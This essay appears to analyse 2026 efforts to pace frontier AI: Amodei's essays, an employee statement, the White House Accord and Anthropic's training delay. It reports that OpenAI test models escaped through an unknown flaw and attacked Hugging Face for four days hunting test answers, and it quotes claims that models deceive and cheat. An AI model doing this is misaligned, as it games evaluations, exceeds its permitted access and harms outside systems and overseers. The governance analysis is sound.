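*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published on 26 January, is mostly about the dangers of "powerful AI", a stricter standard than AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Near the end, he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the formula is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably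 inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". In his view, if one company doesn't build it, others will nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because AI is worth so much and nobody could enforce an agreement.

His argument about the formula is the weakest of the three. Google had the transformer, the data and the chips for a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI built one, but used them differently. Much of the progress since then has come from new research. The evidence supports his other two points better. Rivals matched GPT-3 and o1 within about a year, and the American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946 because the Soviet Union rejected it.

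Amodei called the outcome inevitable without fixing a date. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but said it was not certain that exponential progress would continue. He also rejected the view that AI will inevitably turn against people. He saw AI's abilities rising smoothly even as the public swung between excitement and disappointment. In notes on the essay, Lockwood compares this reading of scaling laws to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's law so that it would survive.

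He did think "a slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment, gain a lead of a few years, and use part of it to build AI more carefully.

### The employees' statement

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that the models attacked Hugging Face and a second company over four days before people detected and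 contained them.

About a week later, employees of the leading AI companies released a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page lists 1,171 names, and a day after the release there were 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and senior managers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

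The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

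That allowed people who disagree about a slowdown to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan made in advance to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new tools won't become excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. Sam Altman says in Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that companies may have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

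### Why no company slows down alone

The statement rests on the claim that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, adds that it is in each company's or country's interest to go as fast as possible even if humanity would be better off going slower.

Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is for A, and the second how good it is for B:

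| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (3 each) than both race (1 each). But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way.

Now suppose they agree to slow down and let outside evaluators in. If one company secretly races, the evaluators find out with probability q, early enough for the other company to start racing too. A company that cheats then gets 1 if the evaluators catch it and 4 if they don't. On average that is

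q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating stops paying once q is above one third. Fairly unreliable evaluators would be enough.

The larger the prize for winning, the higher q has to be. If winning alone were worth 20 instead of 4, q would have to exceed 17/19, or about 89%. Politicians who describe AI as a contest that decides everything therefore make an agreement harder to reach, if others believe them.

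Evaluators also can't get an agreement started, because a company that expects its rival to race anyway gains nothing by slowing down, however good the inspections are. What the companies believe about each other therefore matters. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

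A law with penalties does more than inspections alone. In the table, racing is always worth 1 more than slowing down. If the expected fine for racing (the chance of detection times the size of the fine) is more than 1, each company does better to slow down, whatever it expects the other to do. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine must be more than 2.

The numbers in the table are invented, and they rest on the assumption that both companies prefer a shared slowdown to a race. A company or government that sees little danger in AI won't share that preference, and better inspections won't change its mind.

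### What changed by September

Amodei called for a slowdown in mid-September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of models might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also reported smaller incidents at other companies, including his own.

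He also explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models, he said, deceive, cheat and hack well enough to be worth studying, so an extra year or two could now make a large difference to safety.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
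2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step needs the government's help because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But his view of agreements with authoritarian countries did change. In January he saw no prospect of one beyond cutting off their chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that in September he proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

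The column argues that the more ambitious levels would be nearly impossible to verify. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance.

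The objection holds for satellites but applies less to embedded evaluators, who would see what the chips were doing. Chinese companies would also have to admit evaluators, and so far none has offered. Governments could still count chips and measure electricity use from outside, which would let them limit a country's total compute but not how much of it goes into AI research.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay within two days. OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public.

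The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were hostile to a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later Trump did sign an agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the six other signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

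Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. This monitoring includes checking whether the models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it too. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards. The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether these duties should later become law.

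None of the accord's four duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves.

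In terms of the payoff table, the accord could raise q a little, because outside auditors may notice things a rival can't see. But no company has promised to slow down, so the auditors have no such promise to check.

### Pachocki's limits based on loss

In November Pachocki published an essay giving the losses of OpenAI's models. In it he proposed that companies agree on common limits based on such losses, which auditors could measure.

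If governments limited loss instead of training compute, they would not have to keep tightening the limit as methods improved, because better methods lower the loss just as extra chips do. A developer also knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before paying for reward training or releasing anything, and can usually predict it from smaller runs.

However, the losses that different companies publish can't be compared directly. If OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stop at a loss of 0.70 on their own tests, OpenAI would have to stop soon, but Anthropic would already have broken the promise. Its published losses are on a different scale and are all below 0.3. A shared test set, with loss measured per byte of text, would remove most of this problem. Someone independent would have to keep the test set secret and supervise the measurements.

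Reward training is harder to restrict because it can add ability without lowering the loss, as it did with o1. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable. A workable limit would probably have to combine loss with tests of specific abilities, such as whether a model can run AI research without people.

### The Paris Call, Britain and the United Nations

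On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

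On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

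These last two are invitations, so nobody has yet joined or refused. Guterres at least set a deadline. The G20 is a better setting than the Paris Call for an agreement on pace, because the United States and China are both members. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so Britain may wait for other countries before binding its own companies.

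In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the White House's September steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but governments would need something like it to run a stricter agreement.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei announced the most concrete slowdown any of these efforts has produced. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Smaller research runs continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others.

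A six-week delay matters commercially when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out, but it has little effect on the technology. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, a model that arrives six weeks late has a time horizon about 20% shorter than the one the company would otherwise have had by then.

Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, although safety research can continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. This is one of five principles he proposes for a law. Companies would also have to assess risks before training, internal use, and release, submit to outside testing, accept embedded evaluators, and meet safety standards that become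 stricter as models become more capable. Regulators could block training or release if a company fell short.

A waiting period works best against the extreme form of self-improvement, in which each model builds the next faster than the last one did. If each new model must wait 14 days before starting on the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models work. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six.

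Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that models would reach a dangerous level of ability six generations after such a process starts. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures overstate the delay, because the previous model can continue doing research during each wait. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

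The rest of the industry shows little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models in November with lower losses than the models they were selling, and the large cloud companies planned to spend more on data centres in 2027 than in 2026. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the research loop that worried Amodei in September, because Anthropic still uses its own models for research.

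Apart from Anthropic's delay, the autumn agreements contain no dates for a slowdown. Twelve weeks is a short time to judge an essay's effect, and a law would take much longer, but if developers had wanted to slow down together before any law, they could have announced dates by now.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics think Amodei's proposals mainly serve Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

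The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that expensive rules would stifle new companies and protect established ones. This argument is weaker for ordinary start-ups, because the proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, who already have enormous costs. It is more serious for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model after publishing it and earn less from it. A limit on progress would also tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, in which Anthropic is near the top.

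Self-interest doesn't make the warnings false. Anthropic's delay gave its rivals an opening, which is hard to explain as pure marketing, though a reputation for safety is also worth something to a company about to sell shares. The critics' case better supports the conclusion that a company's promises need outside enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish the bank, whereas an AI company's evaluators can't punish anyone.

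The first months of the evaluator programme support him. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to avoid displeasing the company it evaluates.

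A law would raise a different worry, that companies would capture the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. Public rules for opening and closing such a case, and a right of appeal, would partly address his complaint. Mynavi News reports that Amodei does want regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model.

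### Whether anyone is driving

Like the histories of GPT-3 and o1, these events suggest that individual developers are replaceable. Anthropic stepped back slightly, and Google released its fourth new model in five weeks. Amodei's January remark that others would build the technology nearly as fast has held up, in the sense that no single developer drives progress.

The people who could slow frontier AI in the United States are few enough to sit at one table in the White House, whereas about 200 people once met in Texas to write the chip industry's roadmap. The AI group met with the president and agreed on audits. Some of them had publicly backed a slowdown two weeks earlier, and Trump had publicly refused one. The outcome looks much more like a policy decision than the result of a force beyond anyone's control.

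A different decision might still have failed. Amodei estimated that Chinese developers were six to 12 months behind, and an American slowdown would have let them catch up. American officials would have had to either persuade China to accept inspectors or keep enough chips from it to preserve the lead. In a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in the New Indian Express column, a country that is behind in such a race keeps racing until it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, however few chips it has. If that is right, Amodei's proposal to share information about AI incidents with China may matter more than his proposed export controls.

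So far no decision has changed the pace of the whole field. In January Anthropic must make a smaller decision, whether to start pretraining its next model or to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work.
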